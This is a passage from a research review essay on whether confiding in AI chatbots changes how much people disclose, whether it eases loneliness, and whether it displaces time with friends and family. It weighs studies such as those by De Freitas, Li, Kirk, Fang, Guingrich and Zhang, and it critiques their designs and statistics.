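Conversations outside the laboratory look more intimate, but the comparison with people is weaker. Chin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being*, analysed messages that people in eight countries sent to SimSimi, an entertainment chatbot, between 2016 and 2020. SimSimi searches a database of stored replies, so it isn't a language model in the current sense. Among messages with words such as "depress" and "sad", 50% expressed emotional vulnerability, compared with 8% of about 2,000 Twitter posts on depression.

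That is a huge difference, but Twitter posts are public. People who write "I hate myself" to a chatbot but not publicly might also write it to a close friend. The chatbot users were also less likely than the Twitter users to seek other people's support with problems, such as advice on everyday difficulties. They seem to have wanted to say how they felt more than to get help with a particular problem.

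### Do the reasons people give hold up?

In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions about using chatbots for emotional support. People wrote that a chatbot is always available, doesn't judge, lets them stay anonymous and doesn't burden anyone. People who post about this on Reddit may not be typical of AI users, but the same reasons appear in other studies, and some of these reasons can be tested.

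The absence of judgement is the best-supported explanation. It fits the survey experiments, in which people held back most with interviewers and on sensitive questions, and Lucas's experiment, in which merely believing that a person was listening made people more afraid. One participant who thought the interviewer was automated said, "A human being would be judgmental. I shared a lot of personal things".

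Dogs can't judge either, and people confide in them a lot. *The Value of Companion Dogs as a Source of Social Support* (Bowen, Bulbena and Fatjó, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 501 Spanish dog owners. At least once a week, 70% told their dog things they told nobody else, and half did so every day. Dogs can't understand these secrets or offer advice, so people apparently don't need a good reply, or any reply, to confide. This makes it less surprising that people confided in ELIZA and SimSimi, and it suggests that some of what people tell ChatGPT has little to do with how intelligent it is.

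The wish not to burden others is harder to test. In Lucas's experiment the supposed listener was a researcher doing a job, so participants had little reason to worry about burdening her. The worry is reasonable between friends, although a secret that burdens a friend can also bring the two closer.

AI confidants have the clear advantage of always being available. Shi, Fang and colleagues point out in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) that troubles often come when nobody is free to listen, such as late at night or just after a row with a partner. Laboratory experiments can't measure this advantage because the experimenter makes both the person and the machine available. They may therefore understate how much more willing people are to start with a machine in ordinary life.

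Privacy is the reason that most needs qualifying, because people respond to the privacy they think they have, even when they are wrong. In Lucas's experiment, participants who wrongly believed no one was listening were no more afraid than those who believed it correctly. In 1996, Weisband and Kiesler described an "illusion of privacy" and warned that marketers and website developers would be drawn to computers as a cheap way to get sensitive information out of people.

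SimSimi's terms of service allowed the company to use what people typed to its chatbot, and it gave researchers more than 150,000 messages about sadness and depression for the SimSimi study. The data contained no names, and the company filters out details such as phone numbers. Still, someone who types "ashamed of myself" to a chatbot probably isn't thinking that researchers might read it. The law also generally doesn't protect these messages the way it protects what people tell a therapist or a priest.

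People who call chatbots private often mean private from a husband, a boss or a congregation, and in that sense they are usually right. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted him to leave the room while she used his chatbot, though he could presumably have found a way to read what she typed. Many people care more about the opinion of someone they live with than about a company's access to their conversations. The danger is that they consider only the people around them and overlook what the company, a hacker or a court might later do with the record.

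### How a practical request becomes a confidence

Many people never weigh these reasons because they don't set out to confide. Shi and colleagues argue that emotional support from AI usually begins by accident, during a practical task. For example, a worker who wants help with a tense email starts complaining about the colleague who will receive it, or someone drafting an apology to a partner admits to feeling guilty. The user may then come back because the chatbot responded warmly.

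The way chatbot conversations drift from tasks to personal matters has been compared to friendships at work, where people collaborate for months before one of them mentions a sick parent. This drift might increase disclosure even if people don't prefer confiding in machines. A user who already has a chatbot open can bring up guilt by adding a sentence, without first having to decide that it is worth phoning a friend about.

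The evidence that drift is common is suggestive at best. One analysis looked at a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom hadn't been looking for one. But the community consists of people who became attached to a chatbot, so the analysis can't show how many others used one for years for tasks like writing emails and never confided in it. Shi and colleagues also cite reports from AI platforms that about 3% of conversations involve emotional support. That is a lot of conversations, but the figure doesn't show how they began.

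Shi and colleagues review better evidence from an experiment conducted with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Before and after, the researchers asked participants whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among those who talked only about non-personal topics.

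Practical use alone doesn't seem to make people want to confide in AI. The shift appeared only where conversations could turn personal, which fits the idea of drift but limits where it applies. These are also stated preferences, and someone who says after a month that they would rather talk to ChatGPT may still phone their mother every Sunday.

### What this implies about substitution

Even if people tell machines more, they may tell other people just as much as before. Suppose two women each used to tell a sister five troubles a month, and both now tell a chatbot eight. One still tells her sister all five, while the other tells her sister only two. A study that measured only how much people tell machines would find no difference between the two women. None of the experiments above measured what participants later told their friends.

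The facts that people reveal only to a machine are largely those they would hide from a person, such as drug use or sexual problems. If a soldier tells a virtual interviewer about nightmares that he left off the official form, the machine has not yet replaced a human carer. In a clinic, a doctor could then read his answers and treat him, and Lucas's team intended the interviewer to supplement clinicians in this way. If he tells ChatGPT instead, usually no doctor sees what he wrote.

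Dogs again give a hopeful comparison. During Spain's first COVID-19 lockdown, Bowen and colleagues surveyed 794 dog owners, who said they were playing with their dogs, hugging them and turning to them for comfort more than before. They also confided in their dogs more, but that increase was smaller. The researchers suspect this was because people could still reach their human confidants by video call. If so, having an uncritical listener at home didn't stop people from seeking out human listeners. But chatbots can answer, so they could more plausibly compete with friends than dogs could.

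The risk of substitution is probably greatest for ordinary troubles, such as a rude manager or a bad night with the baby. People have always told each other about these and feel little shame about them, but a chatbot is always available, and a conversation about a task can easily drift to them. A man who complains about his manager to ChatGPT while drafting an email may not feel like repeating it to his wife at dinner. She would not know she had missed anything, especially if he, like the young users who keep their chatbot conversations secret, tells nobody that he talks to one.

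## Does confiding in an AI help as much as confiding in a person?

Talking to a supportive chatbot can make people feel better within minutes, about as much as talking to a stranger does. Over weeks, talking to a stranger seems to reduce loneliness more, though that conclusion rests mostly on one trial. In these studies, as in the experiments on how much people disclose, the human listener is nearly always a stranger rather than a friend or relative.

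### The chatbot that was really a person

In 2018 Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner reported that people benefit as much from confiding in a chatbot as in a person. Their 98 participants used an online chat platform, according to *Replika in the Metaverse* (McStay, 2022), and each conversation lasted 25 minutes. Ho writes in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that the researchers randomly assigned some participants to talk about how they felt about something that worried them, and others to go through their schedule for the day. They also told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person.

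Participants who talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic and better understood afterwards than those who talked about their schedules. They also felt warmer towards their conversation partner. The size of these benefits didn't depend on whether participants thought they were talking to a chatbot or a person.

A person wrote every reply, because chatbots in 2018 couldn't respond well to emotional disclosures. The team varied only whether participants believed they were talking to a chatbot or a person. Lucas's team had done much the same with their virtual interviewer.

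This design can show whether the same words comfort people less when they think a machine wrote them. For example, a student might type that she is afraid of failing her degree, and her partner might ask what she fears would happen next. The experiment tests whether that question helps her less if she believes a chatbot asked it. It can't show whether a chatbot would have thought to ask it. Ho acknowledges this and warns that the limited chatbots then in use might not help as much.

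If the result holds, it matters more today than it did in 2018, because language models now write much better replies. But the sample was small. If the four groups were equal in size, only about 25 people confided in each kind of partner. A comparison that small could easily miss a difference of half a standard deviation, which is more than three times the average benefit of expressive writing.

The finding also covers only how people felt straight afterwards. Ho (2018) reports in her Stanford doctoral dissertation that results for future well-being did differ with the partner's identity. A more recent experiment reversed the deception by using a real chatbot and telling some people it was human. Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that those people disclosed more and found the conversation more emotionally supportive. What people believe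 about their partner therefore seems to matter, at least sometimes.

### Good replies, unpopular label

Because language models can write replies, researchers can now separate the quality of a reply from its label as AI or human. Many measure whether people "feel heard", which means feeling that someone has understood them and listened with attention and respect. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than those written by humans. But people felt less heard once they learned that a message came from AI, according to USC, the researchers' university.

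The two effects roughly cancelled out. When the researchers labelled every message correctly, people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans, according to a summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. People who confide in ChatGPT know they are talking to an AI, so this result applies to them and the AI's advantage in blind comparisons does not.

Most research on this question uses blind comparisons. A meta-analysis of short empathetic replies found that AI had an advantage of 0.55 standard deviations over humans, so people would prefer a random AI reply to a random human one about 65 times in 100. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, cite this figure but point out that in most of the studies people didn't know who had written the replies and couldn't choose whether an AI or a person wrote them.

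Telling people that they are talking to an AI may also reduce how much they put into the conversation. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 German students spend 15 minutes on a task that psychologists use to make strangers feel close. Partners take turns answering increasingly personal questions. When students were told the AI was human, they felt closer to it than to real human partners, at least on emotional topics. When they were told their partner was an AI, they felt less close and wrote shorter answers, though they still developed some closeness.

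Other students or a Google language model had written all the answers in this experiment in advance, so no answer could respond to what a participant had just revealed. The AI's answers seem to have worked better because they disclosed more, but the researchers had asked the model to invent six students and answer as them. An AI confidant that is honest about being an AI can't use that advantage, because it can't present a fictional life as its own.

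### Choosing the AI makes it seem better

People who confide in ChatGPT know it is an AI and have usually chosen to use it. Shi's team tested whether that choice matters. They asked participants to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and say whether they would rather share it with an AI or a human. They then randomly assigned each participant to an AI or a human, regardless of preference, and told them which it was.

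The conversations lasted five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the human was another participant. The AI and the human were both told to be supportive and empathetic. The analysis covered 944 people who had shared an experience.

Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it rated the conversation as more empathetic and enjoyable than those who got a human. Among people who had wanted a human, those who got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than those who got a human, but didn't rate the conversation as more empathetic or enjoyable. The AI's replies were equally empathetic in both groups, according to another language model's scores of the transcripts, so the difference seems to lie in how people perceived the replies.

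So glowing reviews from people who chose to confide in a chatbot are probably a poor guide to how it would suit everyone else. But the experiment is encouraging for people who would prefer a human and can't find one, because participants who preferred a human liked the AI about as much as they liked a human stranger. Those who asked for a human and got one, though, received less emotional support than they had expected.

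That disappointment may be specific to strangers. Between 63% and 76% of participants in these experiments chose the AI over someone they had never met. The 28-day study with OpenAI asked only about "a human", and at the start more participants preferred the human to the AI. Shi and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been thinking of a friend or a therapist.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger and colleagues (2026) let people choose whether a single empathetic response would come from a human or an AI. They chose humans 57% to 62% of the time, according to Michael Inzlicht's website, but rated the AI's empathy higher. People may want something from a human reply that these ratings don't capture, such as knowing that somebody took the trouble to write it.

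### Fifteen minutes with a companion

When people say they feel heard, they are judging the listener. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, instead measured whether people felt better themselves. In one experiment, they randomly assigned people recruited online to chat with an AI companion, chat with another participant, watch YouTube or do nothing for 15 minutes. Another group chatted with the AI but thought it was human. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and after.

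| How people spent 15 minutes | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they thought was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about seven points with either the AI or a person. It rose by about five among those who sat alone with their thoughts, so part of the AI's advantage over doing nothing is that doing nothing made people lonelier. Loneliness fell less among those who watched YouTube, and that fall could have been due to chance.

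The experiment's groups were too small to establish that a chatbot and a person are equally good. The researchers also excluded half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a confusingly worded question, though the results were similar with those people included. Participants didn't have to confide anything either. The chatbot opened by asking how they were and was instructed to be "very talkative", so the experiment tested the effect of company at least as much as the effect of confiding.

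In a larger, week-long experiment, 314 of the people who finished had chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes every day, while 362 had only answered questions about their loneliness. On average, the chatbot users' loneliness fell from 36.6 before each conversation to 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day, but people still got some relief on the seventh.

But the relief apparently didn't build up over the week. Loneliness fell by about 0.9 points a day among the chatbot users and by about 1.4 among those who only answered questions. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have found the daily check-ins themselves caring. Without the second group, the decline among chatbot users would have looked like a lasting benefit of the chatbot.

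The chatbot's design made a large difference. In another experiment, with 1,381 people, a companion instructed to be caring reduced loneliness by nearly nine points in 15 minutes. An assistant that used the same language model but avoided emotional responses reduced it by two points. Whether people felt heard explained the gap better than how competently the chatbot held a conversation.

When the *Journal of Consumer Research* accepted *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, the researchers limited their conclusion to "momentary feelings of loneliness" over a day and a week, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review, although the paper's title doesn't include that limit.

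### Two weeks with a stranger or a chatbot

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia (UBC), wanted to know whether such moments add up. She and her colleagues Dunigan Folk, Abhay Singh, Lyle Ungar and Elizabeth Dunn recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left old friends behind and haven't yet made new ones. The team published the results in 2026, and UBC describes them in *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

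The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student chosen at random. Some texted "Sam", a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with instructions to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. All three activities took place on Discord, a chat app, and students in both texting groups sent about eight to ten messages a day.

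Students filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire before they began and again on day 15. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and by about 2% among those who texted the chatbot Sam or kept a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the drop among those who texted another student was statistically significant.

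Sam did improve students' moods. Those who chatted with it reported less negative mood afterward than those who wrote in journals. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that this immediate relief was similar to the relief from texting a student. If the researchers had measured only mood after each chat, as many studies do, they might have concluded that Sam was as good as a person.

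An analysis of the messages found that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kindness doesn't explain its failure. But students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suggests that supporting someone else makes people feel that they matter, and that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back".

This idea is reasonable and fits everyday experience. A homesick student who reassures another may feel less useless, and perhaps less alone in being homesick. But the trial didn't test it directly, because a fellow student differs from Sam in many other ways. Another student can suggest lunch or turn out to be in the same chemistry class. A third of the students who texted each other exchanged contact details at the end, so some of them probably felt less lonely because they had made a friend. To test Li's explanation,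 researchers could pair students with a human who listens but never mentions their own troubles.

The comparison also wasn't perfectly even, because the paired students met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, which may have given them an advantage. That advantage is partly a real one, since a chatbot can't meet anyone in person, but the result may not apply to strangers who only meet online.

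The choice of students also limits how widely the result applies. They lived among thousands of people their own age, many of whom were looking for friends too. Most weren't very lonely to begin with, which left little room for any activity to reduce their loneliness. Dunn, the senior researcher, says that AI companions might be more valuable to people who are more isolated, such as some elderly adults. The trial split 296 students into three groups, so it could have missed a small benefit from Sam. It found no evidence that chatbots made anyone lonelier.

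### Relief tonight, no change next month

De Freitas's and Li's results mostly answer different questions, so they conflict less than they appear to. De Freitas's team asked people how lonely they felt just after chatting. Li's team asked on day 15, about feelings such as lacking companionship. A chatbot may relieve loneliness after each chat without reducing it over a fortnight. Even in De Freitas's week-long experiment, people's loneliness before each day's chat was about what the general downward trend would predict.

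In a larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British political issues. They also adjusted the AI's inner workings so that it acted warmer and more eager for a relationship with some people, and colder with others.

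The warmer versions put people in a slightly better mood than the colder ones, by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. This advantage shrank over the weeks. After a month, warmth had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being.

People who had talked to the AI about their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who had talked to it about politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, far too small for anyone to notice in themselves. It doesn't show that confiding in the AI did harm, because the political conversations may have done some good. People who had talked about their feelings for a month were about as well as people who had talked to the AI only once, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to those two groups.

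Disappointingly, a month of telling an AI about their troubles helped people no more than a month of discussing policy, which is evidence against a long-term benefit. Perhaps most of them had no serious troubles to tell, since the researchers chose them to resemble the general population, or perhaps people who need to confide don't do it for ten minutes at an appointed time. But expressive writing doesn't do much for the average person either, so it would be surprising if chatbots did.

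The benefits of chatbots for depression and anxiety fade similarly in trials. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found significant benefits in the short term but none in the long term, though most of the trials followed people for eight weeks or less.

Longer-term surveys can't establish whether confiding in an AI helps as much as confiding in a person. Folk and Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. People who increased their use of chatbots tended to be slightly lonelier later, and people who became lonelier tended to use chatbots more. Folk told 404 Media that other changes in people's lives could explain both patterns.

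### Better than what?

The studies also disagree because they compared the AI with different things. The same 15 minutes with a chatbot can look much more helpful when compared with sitting alone than when compared with talking to another person.

| Study | What the AI was compared with | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Hancock and Miner | The same human partner under a different label | 25 minutes | No difference found |
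| Shi and colleagues | A stranger | 5 minutes | AI more empathetic only to people who had chosen it |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one session | A stranger, YouTube or nothing | 15 minutes | Similar fall in loneliness to a stranger |
| De Freitas and colleagues, daily sessions | Answering questions | 7 days | Relief after each session, no faster decline over the week |
| Li and colleagues | A stranger or a one-sentence journal | 2 weeks | No better than the journal; only the stranger reduced loneliness |
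| Kirk and colleagues | Talking to an AI about politics | 4 weeks | Slightly worse emotional health |

The right comparison depends on what the person would have done without the AI. If a man tells ChatGPT about his failing business instead of telling his brother, researchers would have to compare ChatGPT with the brother to find out what he gains or loses. None of these experiments made a comparison like that. A stranger who is required to chat for five minutes is a poor substitute for a brother, so results that put AI "on par" with humans are no evidence that this man lost nothing.

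Evidence on professional listeners is just as thin. In *A pilot study of human–AI conversational interaction and its impact on loneliness* (Trylińska-Tekielska, Fijałkowski and colleagues, 2026), 19 psychology students in Warsaw chose between talking to ChatGPT and talking to a psychologist. Those who chose ChatGPT were lonelier from the start, so the study can't show which helped more.

For someone who has nobody to tell, the relevant comparison is with staying silent or writing the trouble down. A widower who has outlived most of his friends, for example, might type to a chatbot at night about missing his wife. An old friend might well comfort him more, but he doesn't have one to call. He can expect some relief that evening, going by De Freitas's experiments and the better moods of Li's students, but he has little reason to expect to be less lonely in a month. The relief is still worth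 having, especially if he would otherwise lie awake going over the same thoughts.

Even this is partly a guess, because the experiments included few people like him. Li's participants were young and seldom very lonely, and Kleinert's team excluded anyone with mental health problems. A very isolated person might benefit more than a student because any company would be a bigger change, but he might benefit less if he misses someone who knew his wife.

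Having nobody to confide in can sometimes be changed, too. In Li's study, the researchers paired students with people they had never met, and each person sent only a few texts a day. A lonely student can't easily arrange this alone at midnight, but a university could do it for a whole year group at almost no cost. For a university choosing between giving new students a chatbot and giving them each other's contact details, the relevant comparison is between a chatbot and a stranger, and so far strangers have helped more.

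## Do AI confidants draw people away from friends and family?

AI confidants probably have little effect on most users' relationships with friends and family, though nobody has properly tested the effect on the heaviest users. In two randomised trials, a few weeks of daily conversation with a chatbot made little or no measurable difference to people's social lives. Heavy users of companion apps spend less time with other people, but the apps may not be the cause. In one experiment, a chatbot made people more likely to talk to someone, because they had used it to prepare for a conversation they needed to have.

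Almost all of this research measures people's contact with others, or their feelings about that contact, rather than what they confide. If a woman still had lunch with the same friend every week but stopped talking to her about her marriage, most of these studies would record no change in her social life.

### Two predictions from the early internet

Psychologists debated much the same question about the home internet in the 1990s. According to the social displacement hypothesis, giving time and attention to a technology reduces the time people spend with each other. The stimulation hypothesis predicts that using the technology increases their contact with others, as when an exchange of emails leads to a visit.

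The best-known early evidence for displacement came from Robert Kraut, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, whose team gave families in Pittsburgh computers and internet access. In *Internet Paradox* (1998), the team reported on 169 people in 73 households during their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more later talked less with their families at home, had shrinking social circles, and became somewhat lonelier and more depressed. Kraut called this a paradox because they used the internet heavily to communicate, which usually does people good.

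Kraut later revised this conclusion. His team followed up 208 people from the original project over three years and found that the harm had largely disappeared. In a second group, of 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television, heavier internet use generally went with more social contact and better well-being. But extraverts and people with plenty of support did better than introverts and people with little support, some of whom did worse the more they went online.

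A 2007 survey of 1,210 Dutch teenagers by Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter suggests why the results varied. Teenagers used instant messaging mostly to talk to existing friends, and those who used it more spent more time with those friends and had better friendships. Using public chatrooms, where they often talked to strangers, had no such link. The internet seems to have helped people's social lives mainly when they used it to talk to people they already knew.

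That is a reason to doubt that chatbots will turn out as well. When someone emails a brother, the brother is at the other end, but nobody is at the other end of Replika. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, point out that AI companions can occupy people's social attention "without reciprocal human participation", so the people around the user lose out too. If a man talks to Character.AI on Sunday evening instead of ringing his brother, the brother doesn't get a call either. (Kraut is one of Zhang's co-authors.)

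A chatbot could still stimulate contact, but only indirectly, for example by suggesting that the user ring a friend or by helping them work out what to say. It could also displace contact indirectly. After months of talking to a chatbot that is always available and never in a bad mood, a user might start to find friends hard work. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it.

People were already talking to each other less before chatbots became popular. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people carried recorders that captured random snippets of their day. From 2005 to 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 every year, a total drop of 28%. Valeria Pfeifer, who led the analysis, suspects that people now type some of what they used to say. So if a study finds that chatbot users talk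 to people less than they did a year ago, that is weak evidence that chatbots caused the drop unless the study also followed people who don't use them.

### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the larger of the two trials, the one with OpenAI in which many participants became more willing to discuss personal issues with an AI. The researchers also measured how much the 981 participants socialised with friends, family and others.

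The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine versions of the task. Some typed to ChatGPT, some spoke to it and heard a neutral voice, and others spoke to it and heard a more expressive one. Within each group, some people got a personal topic every day (such as what they were most grateful for), some got an impersonal one (such as how history shaped modern technology), and the rest talked about whatever they liked.

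Participants socialised slightly less over the four weeks. The estimated drop was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 5, on which people's scores typically differed by almost a point. With nearly a thousand participants, even that small drop was statistically significant. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group, and Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the time of year could explain the change.

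Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were socialising less at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they had socialised at the start. News reports and later papers often cite this result as a sign of displacement, but the researchers didn't assign people to longer or shorter conversations, so something else could have caused both. For example, someone whose girlfriend left in the second week might have seen fewer people and also talked to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a day instead of five.

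Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are better evidence, and they don't suggest that chatbots displace time with other people. People with the expressive voice socialised slightly more than people who typed, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .09). People assigned personal topics ended up a little lonelier than people who chose their own, but Fang and colleagues don't report that they socialised less. Among people who talked for longer, however, those with the neutral voice socialised less than those who typed, although this result again depends partly on how long people chose to talk.

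The trial was also unlikely to find that chatbots displace much time with friends and family, because participants used them so little. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole month, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the effects of spending whole evenings with a chatbot.

### Three weeks with Replika or Wordle

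The other trial did include people who weren't using a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants had to send in screenshots as proof. The 155 who finished did their assigned activity on more than six days a week on average.

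The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which an 18-item questionnaire measured with questions on topics such as how people felt about their friendships and the things they did with others. They also didn't differ in how much they thought their daily activity had helped or harmed their relationships with family and friends.

One result favours stimulation. After one week and again after two, the Replika users expressed more desire for social contact than the word-game players, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people. But participants rated three statements about wanting someone to talk to, support and company "right now", and none specified a human, so some participants may have wanted another chat with Replika. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third week,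 and the researchers didn't record whether anyone acted on the desire by calling a friend.

The trial found no harm, but it could not detect harm from the time a companion takes up, because the word-game players also spent ten minutes a day on a screen. If those ten minutes came out of time with other people, both groups lost them, and the comparison would show no difference. The trial tested whether talking to a companion affects people's social lives in other ways, for example by satisfying their need for company. It found no sign of that, but with fewer than 80 people in each group it could easily have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation.

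The trial also provides little evidence about confiding. For security reasons, the researchers asked the chatbot group not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifiable, which discouraged the kind of conversation that might replace a talk with a friend.

Most of the chatbot users stopped using Replika when the trial ended. Four weeks later, 14 of the 65 who answered a follow-up survey (22%) had used it again, compared with 62% who had gone back to the word games. Only six were still using Replika. So the average person who is paid to try a companion app doesn't find it very habit-forming. The people who do make a habit of it may be quite different, and trials like this include few of them.

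Users may also be poor judges of how a chatbot affects their relationships. Participants who found Replika more humanlike reported that it helped their relationships with family and friends more, but their social health scores weren't significantly different from those of other participants. It would therefore be good to ask family members, as well as users, whether an AI companion has brought them closer.

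Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues with 149 people. The researchers encouraged 89 of them to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for ten minutes a day, while the other 60 used AI and the internet as usual. The chatbot group became more attached to the chatbot, but they also came to like spending time with people more.

### Lonelier, but not less connected

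*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed about 2,000 adults over a year, long enough to detect changes that a three-week trial would miss. Increases in chatbot use tended to be followed by increases in loneliness, and vice versa. The detailed results fit the idea that chatbots displace human contact less well than this main finding does.

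The survey measured loneliness with a single question about feeling emotionally isolated and a broader measure of how socially connected people felt, which changes more slowly. When people used chatbots more for company, they tended to feel more isolated four months later, but they didn't feel significantly less connected. People who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more.

If chatbots were pulling people away from their friends, we would most expect to see a drop in social connection. Dunn reasonably suggests that no drop appeared because a sense of connection is part of people's stable self-image and changes slowly, so a year may be too short to see one. But it is also possible that a chatbot leaves friendships unchanged and makes some users more aware of what is missing from their lives.

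Both measures track feelings rather than how often people saw their friends, and someone can feel more isolated while seeing the same people just as often. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions. The best-supported finding is that people who feel cut off from others turn to chatbots, so chatbot users would probably have less contact with people even if chatbots had no effect.

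### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* comes closest to testing displacement directly, because its participants reported how much time they spent with others. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with characters such as fictional heroes, romantic partners and therapists. About 12 months later, 439 of them, including 108 who had stopped using the app, answered a second survey.

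The researchers measured how intensely people used the app, whether they used it for companionship, and how much easier they found it to be open and personal with a chatbot (self-disclosure). The intensity measure combined daily time on the app with answers to questions such as how many chatbots the person could comfortably talk to about private matters and how sorry they would be if the chatbots disappeared.

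Heavy use seems more likely to lead to confiding than the reverse. People who used the app intensively in the first survey were more open with it a year later, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier openness. But people who were more open at the start didn't use it more intensively later. This fits the idea that people drift into confiding in a chatbot they already use a lot for other things.

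In the second survey, people who used the app more intensively spent less time with others in person. People who spent less time with others also had lower well-being. From these two links, Zhang and colleagues calculated how much of heavy users' lower well-being might be due to the app displacing in-person time with others.

The first link is −0.17. Because the figures are standardised, this means that if one user's intensity score is a standard deviation higher than another's, we should expect their time with people to be 0.17 standard deviations lower. The second link is about 0.14, so each standard deviation of extra time with people goes with 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. To estimate what intensive use costs through lost time with people, we multiply the two:

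−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The same calculation for companionship and self-disclosure gives almost identical results.

| Aspect of use at the second survey | Link with time spent with people | That time's link with well-being | Product of the two | Link with well-being that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

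An effect of −0.02 is tiny, about a sixth the size of even the small average effect of expressive writing. Well-being here is the average of six answers, each on a seven-point scale, to statements such as "I am satisfied with my life". A loss of 0.02 standard deviations is roughly 0.03 points on that scale, as if one heavy user in five had lowered one of the six answers by one step and the other four had changed none.

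The first link matters more than the product for the question of human care, because losing touch with friends is a loss even if the user feels fine. The link is modest but not trivial (−0.17). In the same analysis, gender predicted time spent with people more strongly, with men reporting less than women (−0.22).

A small average loss can also include large losses for a few people. If one of 20 intensive users gave up most of her friends and ended up half a standard deviation worse off, while the other 19 were unaffected, the average loss would be only 0.025 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues say that an important next step is to find out which users keep their human relationships and which withdraw.

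The paper's abstract overstates how much displacement explains. It says that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. But when the researchers added time with people to the analysis, the link between intensity of use and well-being only shrank from −0.08 to −0.06, so time with people accounts for roughly a quarter of it. The paper presumably treats the link as explained because the remainder was no longer statistically significant, but a real link can fall just short of significance. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the remaining link was larger (−0.11) and statistically significant.

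### Which came first?

The bigger problem is that the −0.17 may not be an effect of chatbot use. The study ran for a year, but the researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they measured both variables in the crucial link at the same time. This part of the study is therefore no better than a single survey at showing cause and effect.

Suppose a woman moves to a new city in March. By June she sees few people outside the office and has started talking to a Character.AI character most evenings because she has nobody to go out with. In the second survey she reports heavy use, little time with people and low well-being. Another woman gets absorbed in the app in March and turns down so many invitations that by June her friends have stopped asking. She gives the same survey answers. The chatbot displaced human contact only for the second woman, but the calculation would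 count both as displacement.

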